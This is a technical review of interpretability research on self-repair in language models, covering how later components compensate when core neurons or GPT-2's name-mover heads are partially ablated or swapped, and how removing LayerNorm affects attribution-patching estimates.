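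A slope can therefore reflect both how the component reacts to the core and how the rest of the network uses the component's output once the core has changed. The second effect resembles the interaction that Vaidyanathan and colleagues found when they patched the same head in two contexts. It is probably a small part of the slope for the largest counterweights, whose slopes reach 1.16, but it could account for much of the measured slope for the many components below 0.05.

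Ahmad and colleagues estimate that rescaling in the final normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the changes they audited. They found the same pattern in the base versions of all four models, before instruction tuning, which suggests that the models acquire counterweights in pretraining.

### How straight the lines are

At one of the half doses, the contribution of Gemma's strongest counterweight, L38.n7088, missed the fitted line by 17.9 standard errors. The departure from the line is therefore real, but it was only 7.2% of the neuron's range. Each point averages over 583 pairs, which makes the standard errors so small that even a slight bend is clear.

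The 7.2% figure probably understates the error, though. The reported errors for this neuron match its data only if they are measured against a range that includes the overshoot doses down to −7, where its contribution is much higher than anywhere between +1 and −1. Measured against the range the line is meant to cover, the error is about 15%. The line also predicts a contribution of −1.06 on true statements in the untouched model, but the measured value is −1.42. One reason is that the law uses the same slope for true and false statements. Between +1 and −1, the average slope was −0.95 on true statements and −0.66 on false ones.

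Other simple curves predict the half doses better. Ahmad and colleagues compared three methods on the 324 held-out averages. Converted to a typical (root-mean-square) miss, their scores are:

| Prediction at doses +½ and −½ | Typical miss, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| Fitted straight line | 4.8 |
| Joining the measured points on either side | 2.4 |
| Quadratic through the three fitted doses | 1.9 |

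If a method captured the response perfectly, noise alone would produce a typical miss of about 1. The response therefore curves measurably even inside the natural range, although precisely measured components dominate these scores and may curve no more than the rest.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge the curvature but call it small because adding a quadratic term changes the slopes by only 0.6% to 2.5%. This doesn't show that the curvature is small, because a quadratic term adds the same amount at λ = +1 as at λ = −1. On evenly spaced doses with equal weights, it therefore has no effect on the fitted slope, however strongly the response bends. Their better evidence is that the straight line explains 65% to 91% of the variation at doses it was not fitted to.

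A harder test leaves out one of the five doses between +1 and −1 and predicts it from the other four. For the three inner doses, the median error was 8% to 9% of a component's range. For the two end doses, which lie beyond the points used to fit the line, the median was about 17%, and roughly 60% of those predictions were off by more than two standard errors. Fitted lines normally lose some accuracy at the ends, but here even a short extension, such as from −½ to −1, roughly doubled the error.

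L31.n13669, a counterweight in Mistral, had the worst fit among the influential components. Its line had an R² of 0.72 on the three doses used to fit it, but −0.01 on the half doses. It also had the largest contribution of any counterweight in the Mistral results, about −2 on each kind of statement in the untouched model.

The effects of the two core neurons don't simply add up either. Ahmad and colleagues report that at low doses, dosing both neurons changed the later components by more than the sum of the separate changes. They suggest that when only one core neuron is dosed, the other still carries part of the signal. The joint change did exceed the sum in Mistral. In Gemma, fully inverting each core neuron alone raised the counterweights' average contribution by 0.34 and 0.13, and inverting both raised it by 0.43, slightly less than the sum of 0.47. At the largest dose, the joint rise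 fell much further short, at 0.89 against a sum of 1.29.

### Beyond full inversion

Below λ = −1 (full inversion), only ten of the 68 components stayed within two standard errors of their lines at any dose, and five of those did so all the way to −7. All ten have very small slopes, at most 0.011, compared with 1.16 for the steepest component in the study. With effects this small, the standard errors are large relative to the response, so a response can curve noticeably and still stay within two standard errors of the line. The ten are therefore weak evidence that some responses stay linear over a wide range.

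Ahmad and colleagues attribute the departures to saturation, but their measurements for some of the largest counterweights suggest a more complicated explanation. The table adds the contributions on true and false statements, and each column after the first is two units further down the dose scale than the one before.

| Counterweight | λ = +1 | λ = −1 | λ = −3 | λ = −5 | λ = −7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
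| Gemma L38.n7088 | −2.14 | 1.09 | 3.26 | 3.77 | 3.94 |
| Qwen L27.n13033 | −5.74 | −1.01 | 6.15 | 8.40 | 8.73 |
| Qwen L27.n4228 | −1.71 | 0.06 | 0.78 | 3.01 | 5.58 |
| Mistral L31.n8773 | −1.52 | 0.07 | 2.33 | 3.24 | 3.17 |
| Mistral L31.n13669 | −4.01 | −3.09 | 0.44 | 1.53 | 1.10 |

Only the Gemma neuron's response flattens steadily from the start. The response of L27.n13033 in Qwen rises by 4.73 over the first two units of dose and by 7.16 over the next two, then flattens. L31.n13669 in Mistral accelerates the most, rising by 0.92 at first and then by 3.53. L27.n4228 shows no sign of levelling off by −7.

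The doses at which contributions cross zero also suggest that the response does not saturate. The fitted line for L31.n13669 crosses zero at λ = −8.9, but the measured contribution crosses at about −2.8. (In the paper's other unit, which counts full swaps, these are 4.96 and 1.88.) Saturation would have delayed the crossing, because a response that flattens needs a larger dose to reach zero than its line predicts. By the paper's estimates, 20 components across Qwen and Mistral have a fitted or measured crossing beyond full inversion, and 13 of them crossed earlier than their lines predicted.

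Ahmad and colleagues argue that these early crossings are partly an artefact of interpolating on a saturating curve, but that would make the estimated crossings too late. They had no measurements between −1 and −3, so they estimated each crossing by drawing a straight line between the nearest measured doses. A curve that rises and flattens lies above the straight line between any two of its points, so it reaches zero before the line does. The estimate can be too early only if the response steepens between the two doses, which would mean it isn't saturating there.

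L31.n13669 also fits the proportional account of self-repair poorly. Between +1 and −1 its contribution changes little for a neuron of its size, and then it rises sharply. It behaves more like a component that switches on once enough of the signal is gone, although it already pushes against the right answer in the untouched model and reacts slightly to small doses. Extrapolating from its slope within the natural range would badly underestimate how much it compensates at larger doses.

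The margin of the whole network steepens past full inversion as well:

| Model | λ = +1 | λ = −1 | λ = −3 | λ = −5 | λ = −7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 7.8 | 3.7 | −1.4 | −6.8 | −12.3 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 9.5 | 4.4 | −2.3 | −5.6 | −7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.8 | 8.5 | −4.7 | −15.8 | −23.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 11.6 | 5.0 | −3.9 | −10.5 | −15.9 |

In all four models, the step from −1 to −3 lowered the margin 23% to 36% more than the step from +1 to −1 did. The average answer also flips from right to wrong in this step. The later steps were smaller in Gemma, Qwen and Mistral. Gemma caps its final logits, which may account for some of its flattening, but Qwen's response also flattens without such a cap. In Llama, the only model with a single core neuron, each step lowered the margin slightly more than the one before, through the largest dose tested.

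## Removing GPT-2's name-mover heads by degrees

Researchers first saw self-repair in GPT-2 small, on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. When they ablated the three attention heads that write the correct name, other heads took over and the model still answered correctly. Two experiments from 2026 changed the output of these name-writing heads by degrees. One scaled all three towards zero, and the other moved two of them towards their output on a prompt with the names exchanged. The results bear on whether the other heads react in proportion to the loss or only once it is large.

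### The heads that write the name

Wang and colleagues traced the task to a circuit of 26 heads. On the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", early heads detect that John appears twice. Heads in layers 7 and 8 carry this information to the last token, where it keeps later heads from attending to John. Three *name movers* then attend to Mary and copy that name to the output. They are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9.

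Two *negative name movers*, 10.7 and 11.10, also attend to Mary but lower its logit. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues showed in *Copy Suppression* (2023) that 10.7 does the same on ordinary text. If earlier layers predict a word that already appears in the text, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, lowering the logit of "love" makes "war" more likely.

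Wang and colleagues then mean-ablated all three name movers at once. The logit difference, which averages 3.56 in the intact model, fell by only 5%. Other heads were now writing the name, and the researchers called the eight with the largest direct effect *backup name movers*. This kind of self-repair may also partly explain why patching head 9.9 had so little effect on the clean prompt in the noising experiments described earlier.

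### Self-repair beyond the IOI task

Wang and colleagues guessed that backup heads come from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favours redundancy. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the whole explanation. They ablated one attention layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and measured how the later layers' contributions to the answer's logit changed. When they ablated a middle layer, these changes made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. Some later attention layers raised the logit more than before, and some late MLP layers lowered it less.

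McGrath and colleagues describe these effects as approximately linear, but the linear relationship is across prompts, not doses. Each point is a full ablation on a different prompt, and compensation was larger on prompts where the ablated layer had contributed more. The same line would appear if, on every prompt, the later layers did nothing until half the ablated layer's output had been removed and then restored 70% of it.

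Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct contribution to it. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Averaged over a million tokens, many later heads in Pythia-1B showed self-repair, but it was incomplete. It also varied widely between tokens, and in Pythia-410M it ranged from almost nothing to more than the head's whole contribution.

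They traced part of the self-repair to the final normalisation and part to small sets of neurons, which changed from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten strongest repairers on more than 16% of the tokens they examined. They concluded that self-repair probably had no single explanation. All their ablations were full, so the noise could come from the doses, the reactions, or both.

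### Scaling three heads down together

*Conditional Co-Ablation* tests partial doses by multiplying the outputs of all three name movers by 1 − α, with α rising from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25. At each dose it measures the margin between the two names, the length of the backup heads' output vectors relative to the intact model, and the further fall in the margin from also ablating a backup head. It takes the same measurements on randomly chosen heads.

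| Dose α | Margin | Fall since last dose | Backup output length | Random output length | Further fall from ablating a backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.583 | – | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.047 |
| 0.25 | 2.502 | 0.081 | 1.038 | 1.002 | 0.062 |
| 0.5 | 2.441 | 0.061 | 1.077 | 1.003 | 0.076 |
| 0.75 | 2.398 | 0.043 | 1.114 | 1.005 | 0.090 |
| 1 | 2.357 | 0.041 | 1.150 | 1.006 | 0.104 |

The backups react from the first quarter of the removal onwards, and both measures of their reaction rise in nearly equal steps. The margin falls less than proportionally. The first quarter lowers it by 0.081, and at that rate full removal would lower it by 0.324. The actual drop is 0.226, about 70% of that.

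The size of the bend is uncertain because the table has no error bars. Elsewhere in the paper, removing the same three heads lowers the margin from 2.574 to 2.290, a loss of 0.284 instead of the table's 0.226. The difference between those two losses is larger than either of the last two steps in the table. Still, no step is larger than the one before it, and a straight line with random error would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

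The backups seem to respond less evenly when the dose is the number of heads removed. Fully ablating the name movers one at a time, starting with the one whose removal hurt most, raised the backups' output length by 0.031, then 0.051, then 0.068. One possible reason is that head 10.0 comes after the other two and can replace part of their output until it is ablated too. Scaling all three together avoids this because the proportions between them stay fixed.

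### Why proportional compensation can't bend the curve

Suppose the name movers directly contribute D to the margin, and later components make up a fixed fraction c of whatever is lost. At dose α the loss is

αD − cαD = (1 − c)Dα

which is a straight line. Compensation of this kind makes the slope shallower but can't bend it. If the backups react in proportion to the dose, the bend in the margin must come from somewhere else.

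The direct contributions to the margin show how much compensation there is to explain. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports them for the intact model and after full removal:

| Source | Intact | Name movers removed |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 2.519 | 0 |
| Eight backups | 0.567 | 1.680 |
| Other 133 heads | −0.773 | 0.392 |
| Margin | 2.574 | 2.290 |

The name movers lost 2.519 but the margin fell by only 0.284, so the rest of the network made up 89% of the loss. The eight backups supplied slightly less than half of the compensation. The other 133 heads, including the two negative name movers, supplied slightly more than the backups. As a group, they pushed against the right answer in the intact model and towards it after the removal.

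The bend requires little extra compensation. Each quarter of the dose removes about 0.63 of direct contribution. In the first quarter the margin fell by 0.081, so compensation was about 0.55. In the last quarter the margin fell by 0.041, so compensation was about 0.59. This 7% increase halved the loss because the loss is a small difference between two large quantities. The percentages are approximate because the calculation combines two slightly different runs, but even a very slight curve in the compensation would bend the margin noticeably.

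The same arithmetic is evidence against a threshold. If later heads responded only after much of the signal had been removed, the first quarter of the dose would have caused a drop of close to 0.63, nearly eight times the measured drop.

The extra compensation could still come from the backups. The length of their output rose by 15% while their joint contribution tripled, so length is a poor measure of how much a head contributes. Most of the change must be in the direction of their output, which could turn towards the right name in unequal steps. The last column of the first table is better evidence of equal steps because it measures an effect on the margin. But it comes from ablating backups individually, and the remaining heads could compensate again each time.

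They seem to compensate again. After removing the name movers, the experimenters froze all eight backups at the outputs they had in the intact model, so they couldn't react. The margin fell by a further 0.57, about half of the 1.11 that the backups had added to their direct contribution.

The other 133 heads are at least as likely a source, and nobody measured them at partial doses. Many later heads change where they attend in response to the name movers, and attention weights pass through a softmax, so equal steps in the name movers' output needn't produce equal steps in the response. Later MLP layers could also be a source. The final normalisation alone would probably bend the margin the other way, because each further step in shrinking the name movers usually shortens the residual stream by less, and so amplifies the remaining contributions by less.

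Repeating the partial removal with groups of later components frozen at their outputs from the intact model could narrow down the cause. If freezing the negative name movers, for example, made the margin change linearly with the degree of removal, their response to the removal would be the likely cause of the curvature.

### Recruited backups or released opposition

There are two common explanations for the later heads' behaviour. One is that removing the name movers activates backup heads that were idle. The other is that some heads were already opposing the name movers, and removing the name movers reduces that opposition without activating any idle heads.

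The effect of a full ablation on the output doesn't distinguish these accounts. In a hypothetical example, a name mover contributes 1 to the margin and an experimenter scales its output to x = 1 − α. Any one of three later components could restore 70% of the margin lost under full ablation. The figures for the first come from an example by Rushing and Nanda.

| Later component | Its contribution at α = 0 | At α = 0.5 | At α = 1 | Total loss at α = 0.5 | Total loss at α = 1 |
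|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposes in proportion, −0.7x | −0.7 | −0.35 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Backs up in proportion, 0.7(1 − x) | 0 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.15 | 0.3 |
| Switches on above α = 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 |

Full ablation lowers the output by 0.3 in every row and raises the later component's contribution by 0.7. A half dose distinguishes the component that switches on from the other two, but the output falls by the same amount for both of those. The experimenter has to measure the later component's contribution in the intact model to tell them apart.

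Even then, a proportional backup and a proportional opposing component react to the name mover in the same way and differ only in what they contribute on their own. The backup's 0.7(1 − x) equals 0.7 − 0.7x, which is the opposing component's line raised by a constant. One could equally describe such a backup as a head that would write the name by itself but that the name mover suppresses.

On the IOI task, the negative name movers fit the second account well. They lower the correct name's logit in the intact model, and McDougall and colleagues found that they do so in response to the name movers. When the name movers stop predicting a name, the negative name movers have less to suppress. McDougall and colleagues estimate that this explains 39% of the self-repair on the task. They found that the backup heads work differently. These heads have no large negative effect in the intact model and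 start to contribute after the ablation.

Other evidence suggests that the name movers suppress the backup heads. Rushing and Nanda observed backup heads copying names on some ordinary text without any ablation. When they gave the backups the residual stream that the name movers normally read, the backups also began to copy names. So the backups can already copy names, and something the network adds to the residual stream between the name movers' input and the backups' usual input must suppress this ability.

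Rushing and Nanda also found a head that responds to its own output. In GPT-2 medium, they added the output of head 21.1 to the stream it reads, at one, three and five times its normal size. The head's direct contribution fell roughly in proportion to the amount added. A similar graded response to output already in the stream would explain why the backup heads in GPT-2 small respond to even a quarter of the dose.

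### The affine law on the same heads

Ahmad and colleagues also tested their affine law on this circuit. They dosed two of the name movers, 9.6 and 9.9, on 300 pairs of prompts with the two names exchanged. The scale was the same as for the true-or-false neurons, from +1 (untouched) to −1 (a full swap). As before, a negative slope marks a counterweight, whose contribution to the right answer rises as the name movers' signal weakens.

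| Head | Role | Slope | Standard error | Follows the law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10.7 | Negative name mover | −0.886 | 0.021 | Yes |
| 11.2 | Backup | −0.127 | 0.010 | Yes |
| 10.2 | Backup | −0.084 | 0.006 | Yes |
| 11.6 | Backup | −0.058 | 0.005 | Yes |
| 10.0 | Name mover | −0.055 | 0.012 | Yes |
| 11.10 | Negative name mover | −0.035 | 0.025 | No |
| 11.9 | Backup | −0.018 | 0.002 | Yes |
| 10.10 | Backup | −0.018 | 0.007 | Yes |
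| 10.6 | Backup | −0.012 | 0.007 | No |
| 10.1 | Backup | −0.004 | 0.006 | No |

(The roles are those that Ahmad and colleagues assign. Head 11.6 is not among the eight backups in *Conditional Co-Ablation*.)

By Ahmad and colleagues' criteria, seven of the ten later heads follow the law, and all seven are counterweights. They conclude that what looked like backup is the release of a coupling that was already active. The result for head 10.7 strongly supports this. Its slope is seven times as steep as the next steepest, and McDougall and colleagues had already identified it as a head that suppresses whatever the model is about to copy.

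The result shows that the other six heads react in a graded way, but not that they opposed the right answer before the ablation. The label "counterweight" depends only on the sign of the slope. Head 10.0 has a negative slope, yet it is one of the three name movers and writes the correct name in the intact model. The backups as a group also push towards the right answer before any ablation, with a direct contribution of 0.567. These heads resemble the second row of the invented example more than the first.

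The test for straightness is also loose. Ahmad and colleagues counted a response as affine if the coefficient of an added quadratic term was no larger than the linear coefficient. At that limit, the slope is three times its average at one end of the natural range and has the opposite sign at the other. The seven heads' responses were much straighter, with a median R² of 0.971, but with three evenly spaced doses, a curve four times as steep at one end as at the other can have the same R².

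Predictions at the half doses were close, with a median error of 0.23 standard errors over 40 averages. Only two missed by more than two standard errors, both for head 10.7. Chance alone would give a median error of about 0.67 if the standard errors described the noise between doses correctly. They are probably too large for this comparison, because using the same prompts at every dose would shift all the results in the same direction. The small errors therefore don't rule out a modest bend in the response.

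### What the three exceptions leave open

Heads 10.1 and 10.6 hardly changed in response to the swap. This is surprising for 10.6, because *Conditional Co-Ablation* uses it as an example of a dormant backup. When the experimenters removed all three name movers, the direct contribution of 10.6 tripled from 0.07 to 0.21.

The two experiments may disagree because the name movers still write a name after a swap. At dose 0 they write a blend of both names, and at −1 they write the wrong one at full strength. A backup head that responds to a missing name might not respond to a wrong one, whereas head 10.7 suppresses whichever name the model is about to copy. The relative sizes of the effects fit this explanation. In the dose test, the slope of head 10.7 is almost three times the combined slopes of the five backups that passed. Under full removal, the backups supplied nearly half of all the compensation.

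The disagreement may also have other causes. Ahmad and colleagues left head 10.0 free to react, and they measured each head's total effect instead of its direct contribution. The count of exceptions also depends on the convention for reference runs. Under the one they had used for the true-or-false neurons, all ten heads had reliable slopes. Scaling the name movers towards zero while measuring each later head in the same way would show whether the type of dose matters.

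The third exception, head 11.10, did react, but its contribution fell and then rose within the natural range, so a straight line fit it poorly (R² = 0.41). Ahmad and colleagues suspected that 11.10 mostly responds to the name movers through head 10.7, so they added 10.7 to the heads they were dosing. The R² rose to 0.97 and the slope became almost four times as steep, while the slopes of the other heads changed by at most 27%.

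This is good evidence that head 10.7 causes the curve in head 11.10's response. The response of 11.10 follows a straight line when the experimenter controls 10.7, but in an ordinary ablation of the name movers, 10.7 also changes and 11.10 follows the curve. Ahmad and colleagues describe 10.7's own response as strongly curved, although it passes their test for the affine law and is by far the largest of the ten heads' responses.

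## Removing the normalisation layers from GPT-2

Every normalisation layer divides by the size of the stream, which changes with the dose. Nanda and others therefore suspected that normalisation caused many of the errors in linear estimates. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* by training GPT-2 to work without its normalisation layers. The gradient estimates were no more accurate afterwards.

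### How dividing by length bends a response

Suppose the stream has length 10 and a component adds a vector of length *t* at right angles to it. The new length is √(100 + t²). After normalisation to length 1, the amount of the added vector left in the stream is

t / √(100 + t²)

(RMSNorm also multiplies by a constant, and LayerNorm first subtracts the vector's mean, but both of those steps are linear.)

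| Length added | Readout | Prediction from the initial slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0995 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.287 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.995 | 10 |

Extrapolating from the initial slope overestimates the readout by 4% for a vector three-tenths as long as the residual stream, but predicts ten times the actual readout for a vector ten times as long as the stream. The readout can never exceed 1.

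The slope comes from the Jacobian, the matrix of first derivatives. If *h* is the stream and ĥ is the vector of length 1 that points the same way, the Jacobian is

(1/|h|)(I − ĥĥᵀ)

The first factor reduces the effect of a write as the stream gets longer. The second removes the part of a write that points along the stream, because that part changes only the stream's length. Both factors reduce the slope as the dose rises. At t = 10 the stream has length 14.1, so the first factor is 0.071. The added vector is now at 45 degrees to the stream, so the second factor removes half of any further addition. The slope is therefore 0.035, about a third of its initial value.

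In this example the second derivative at zero dose is exactly zero. Zhang and Wang's reliability score would also be zero, however large the patch. If the stream already favoured one answer, the response would also have a quadratic term, because lengthening the stream shrinks the existing logit difference.

As Nanda pointed out, how close the response is to linear depends on the size of the patch relative to the rest of the residual stream. A single head's output is usually a small part of the stream, so the response to patching it is nearly linear.

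### How ablation amplifies what remains

Removing a component can shorten the stream, and the final normalisation then multiplies everything that remains by a larger number. Rushing and Nanda derived the effect for a head whose output goes straight to the final normalisation. If *S* is the scale that the layer divides by before the ablation and *S′* is the scale after it,

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct effect

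In an invented example, the stream has length 10 and the correct token has a logit of 10. A head's output has length 1 and a cosine similarity of 0.3 with the stream, and it adds 0.5 to that logit.

| Share of head removed | Length of stream | Logit | Fall in logit | Fall if the scale stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| 0.5 | 9.86 | 9.89 | 0.113 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 9.75 | 9.75 | 0.253 | 0.5 |

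The rescaling cancels about half of the loss, but the response stays nearly proportional, since removing half the head has 45% of the full effect. The gradient already includes most of the rescaling, so it predicts a fall of 0.2 for full removal, while an estimate that holds the scale constant predicts 0.5. Normalisation can therefore cause much of the self-repair while adding little curvature.

If the cosine similarity were 0.6 instead of 0.3, removing the head would raise the logit by 0.07, even though the head contributes to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda observed such reversals when they zero-ablated a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M. In that model, attention heads and MLP neurons in the same layer read the same input, so no later component could have reacted to the ablation, and only the final normalisation could have caused the reversals.

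For another last-layer head in the same model, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its direct effect was largest. The normalisation scale fell on 91% of these tokens under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation. They suggest that when a head strongly predicts a token, other components usually predict it too, so the head's output points partly in the same direction as the residual stream. Removing that output shortens the stream, and a replacement from an unrelated prompt is unlikely to point the same way and restore the lost length.

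### Training GPT-2 to do without LayerNorm

LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and applies a learned scale and offset. Only the division is nonlinear. Baroni and colleagues replaced the standard deviation, which differs at every token, with a fixed value, its average over a batch of text. The layer is then a linear map plus a constant, and both can be merged into the neighbouring weights.

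Making this replacement everywhere at once broke the model beyond repair, so they did it in stages while fine-tuning on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers, they separately removed the normalisation before the MLP, before the queries and keys, and before the values. With the final normalisation, that makes 37 removals. They started with the normalisation before the MLPs and removed the final normalisation last, leaving two or three training steps between removals so that the loss could settle.

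They also added a penalty for differences in the stream's standard deviation between token positions. In GPT-2 medium, the stream at the first token normally grows to a length of about 3,600, nearly ten times the length at other positions. Without LayerNorm, it stayed between about 300 and 500. The network learned to keep the lengths similar even in runs without the penalty.

The whole process took 300 steps, or about 157 million tokens, for GPT-2 small. An earlier version by Heimersheim, *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, used 500 million. The table gives the average loss on OpenWebText text held out from training, where lower is better. The middle column shows a control model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorm.

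| Model | Original | Fine-tuned, with LayerNorm | Fine-tuned, without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| GPT-2 medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| GPT-2 large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| GPT-2 XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

The models without LayerNorm beat the originals here only because of the extra training on this kind of text. Their loss was 0.014 to 0.067 higher than the controls', which lowers the typical probability of the correct token by 1% to 6%. On a filtered version of The Pile, a broader collection of text, their loss was 0.03 to 0.10 higher than the best model's. Longer fine-tuning did not close the gap.

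The 2025 paper concluded that LayerNorm can't play a substantial role in language modelling. The later conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, claims only that these models can perform comparably without it. The narrower claim fits the evidence better, since the largest model tested has 1.5 billion parameters.

### Gradient estimates did not improve

Baroni and colleagues then compared attribution patching with real patches in three versions of GPT-2 small: the original, the fine-tuned control and the version without LayerNorm. They used 480 IOI prompts, each paired with variants that had the names in other orders, and patched the whole residual stream before each layer at each token position. Nanda had found the estimates especially poor for patches to the whole residual stream, and had called LayerNorm a particularly thorny nonlinearity.

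The results were similar in all three models. For each layer, Baroni and colleagues summed the absolute errors over token positions in the control and subtracted the same sum for the model without LayerNorm, so a positive difference would mean that removing LayerNorm had helped. The average difference over the twelve layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082. That average is only about one standard error from zero, so there is no sign of an improvement or of a real deterioration. They conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinearities in the network.

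*Direct logit attribution*, another shortcut, estimates a head's direct effect on a logit by holding the final normalisation's scale constant. Its average error was 49% of the average true effect in the original GPT-2 small and 58% in the control. Without LayerNorm the error was zero, because the remaining steps are linear.

The worked ablation example shows how both results can be true. Direct logit attribution ignores the change in scale, so it predicts a fall of 0.5 instead of 0.253. Attribution patching includes the change in scale to first order, because its gradient passes through the normalisation layer. Removing LayerNorm therefore eliminates all of the error in direct logit attribution, but only the part of the error in attribution patching that comes from curvature.

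### What the result rules out

The experiment is good evidence that normalisation was not the main source of error for these patches. The control had the same fine-tuning, so the extra training alone can't explain why the estimates did not improve. But the result covers one task in one small model, and the choice of prompts may have favoured it.

The IOI prompts in each pair differ only in their names, so their streams near the output may be very similar. If two streams have equal length and opposite logit differences, the gradient through the final normalisation estimates the effect of swapping them as (1 + c)/2 times its true size, where *c* is their cosine similarity. In the earlier example with c = 0.5, the estimate was 25% too low. At c = 0.9 it would be 5% too low, so removing LayerNorm would correct only a small error. Normalisation could matter more for patches between less similar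 prompts.

The fine-tuned network could also have replaced one source of curvature with another. Without LayerNorm, a patch that lengthens the residual stream vector also enlarges the inputs to every later head and neuron, and can push a softmax or an MLP function further along its curve. The resulting errors may have grown as the normalisation errors disappeared, and comparing total errors can't distinguish this from normalisation never having mattered. Repeating the patching test on a model with only some of its normalisation layers removed would help. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) describes a method that phases out the internal normalisation layers together and keeps the final one by default, so testing such a model would separate the effect of the final layer from the effects of the others.

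Jafari and colleagues found that RelP estimated the effects of residual-stream patches much better than the plain gradient did. RelP holds the normalisation scale constant, but it also changes the gradient through MLP neurons. The published comparison tests both changes together, so it does not necessarily contradict the result without LayerNorm. Given that result, the MLP change is the more likely cause of the improvement. Applying each rule separately would test this.

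The result also doesn't apply to very large doses. A patch replaces one natural stream with another of roughly similar length, so it stays far from the ceiling in the first table. GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm has no such ceiling, and its average loss on unfiltered text from The Pile was 130, compared with 2.4 for the original, even though the median losses were close (1.09 and 1.01). Three text samples caused the difference. They contained characters that were missing from the fine-tuning data, such as tabs and page breaks, and the loss on single tokens reached 5 million. A final normalisation prevents losses of that size, because a stream of fixed length can produce only logits of limited size.

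Some components also work almost entirely through normalisation. GPT-2 medium has *confidence neurons* in its last MLP layer, which write long vectors that affect all logits about equally. These vectors barely change the differences between logits directly, but they lengthen the residual stream, so the final normalisation shrinks every difference. For example, adding a vector of length 5 at right angles to a stream of length 10 shrinks the differences by 11%. When Baroni and colleagues mean-ablated the three strongest confidence neurons, the loss rose in the original model but did not change in the version without LayerNorm. The curve in a confidence neuron's dose-response relationship therefore comes from normalisation, however much normalisation contributes to the error for a typical patch.

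### How much self-repair is rescaling?

Rushing and Nanda estimated that the final normalisation restores about 30% of a head's direct effect, on average across many layers and models. They calculated each head's total self-repair on the tokens where its direct effect was largest, then subtracted the changes in the direct effects of all later heads and MLP layers. They attributed the rest to normalisation. They sometimes describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, but they calculated it as a share of the head's direct effect.

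They recommend treating the figure as a rough indication. The shares varied so much between tokens that they set negative values to 0% and values above 100% to 100% before averaging, which can create a positive average from noise. If normalisation restored 60% of the effect on half the tokens and made the loss 60% worse on the other half, the true average would be zero, but the adjusted average would be 30%. The consistent fall in scale for the Pythia-160M head suggests the effect is real, at least for that head, but its average size is much less certain.

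Ahmad and colleagues reached a much lower figure for the true-or-false neurons. They use *recruitment* to mean the change in a later component's contribution after the core is dosed, and they checked how much of it the final normalisation could explain. They measured the size of the stream just before the final normalisation on 50 pairs of statements each for Llama, Gemma and Qwen. The *gain* is this size in the untouched model divided by its size in the dosed one. A gain above 1 means that the final normalisation amplifies every contribution.

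| Model | Statements | Gain at full swap | Gain at four times a full swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | True | 1.023 | 1.157 |
| Llama-3-8B | False | 0.992 | 1.032 |
| Gemma-2-9B | True | 0.997 | 0.926 |
| Gemma-2-9B | False | 1.080 | 1.086 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | True | 0.996 | 0.890 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | False | 1.024 | 0.985 |

If rescaling were the only change, a component's new contribution would be its old one multiplied by the gain. For neuron L27.n13033 in Qwen, the contribution on true statements was −2.86 in the untouched model and rose by 6.94 at the largest dose. Multiplying −2.86 by the gain, 0.890, gives −2.55, a rise of 0.315, or 4.5% of the measured rise. That was the highest share among the twelve cases in the audit, which covered one prominent counterweight per model. In six cases, rescaling would have moved the contribution in the opposite direction to the measured change. Rescaling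 also can't explain why contributions changed sign, because the gain is always positive.

This is strong evidence that rescaling at the final normalisation doesn't explain the recruitment of these three neurons. The audit doesn't measure the effect of the earlier normalisation layers, which also rescale the inputs to later heads and neurons.

### Why deletion and swapping give different answers

Part of the gap between 30% and 4.5% comes from the type of intervention. When an experimenter adds a vector δω to the stream *h*, the squared length becomes

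|h|² + 2δ(h·ω) + δ²|ω|²

Adding a vector d to the residual stream x changes its squared length to |x|² + 2x·d + |d|². Deleting a component that points along the stream makes the middle term negative, and the last term is usually too small to cancel it, so the stream gets shorter. Replacing the component with its negative doubles d, which doubles the middle term but quadruples the last one.

Suppose the core writes a vector of length 3 at right angles to the rest of the stream, and the stream's total length is 10. Deleting the core's output shortens the stream to 9.54, which raises the gain from 1 to 1.05. Reversing the output leaves the length at 10 and the gain at 1. Two full swaps take the core's output from 3 to −9, which lengthens the stream to 13.1 and lowers the gain to 0.76.

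The gains for Gemma and Qwen on true statements fit this pattern, since they are close to 1 at a full swap and fall at larger doses. Llama's stream kept getting shorter on true statements, even at four times a full swap. Ahmad and colleagues attribute this to Llama's single core neuron, whose output is smaller, so the middle term dominates up to larger doses. They warn that their audit doesn't apply to deletions, for which they would still hold the scale constant as a control.

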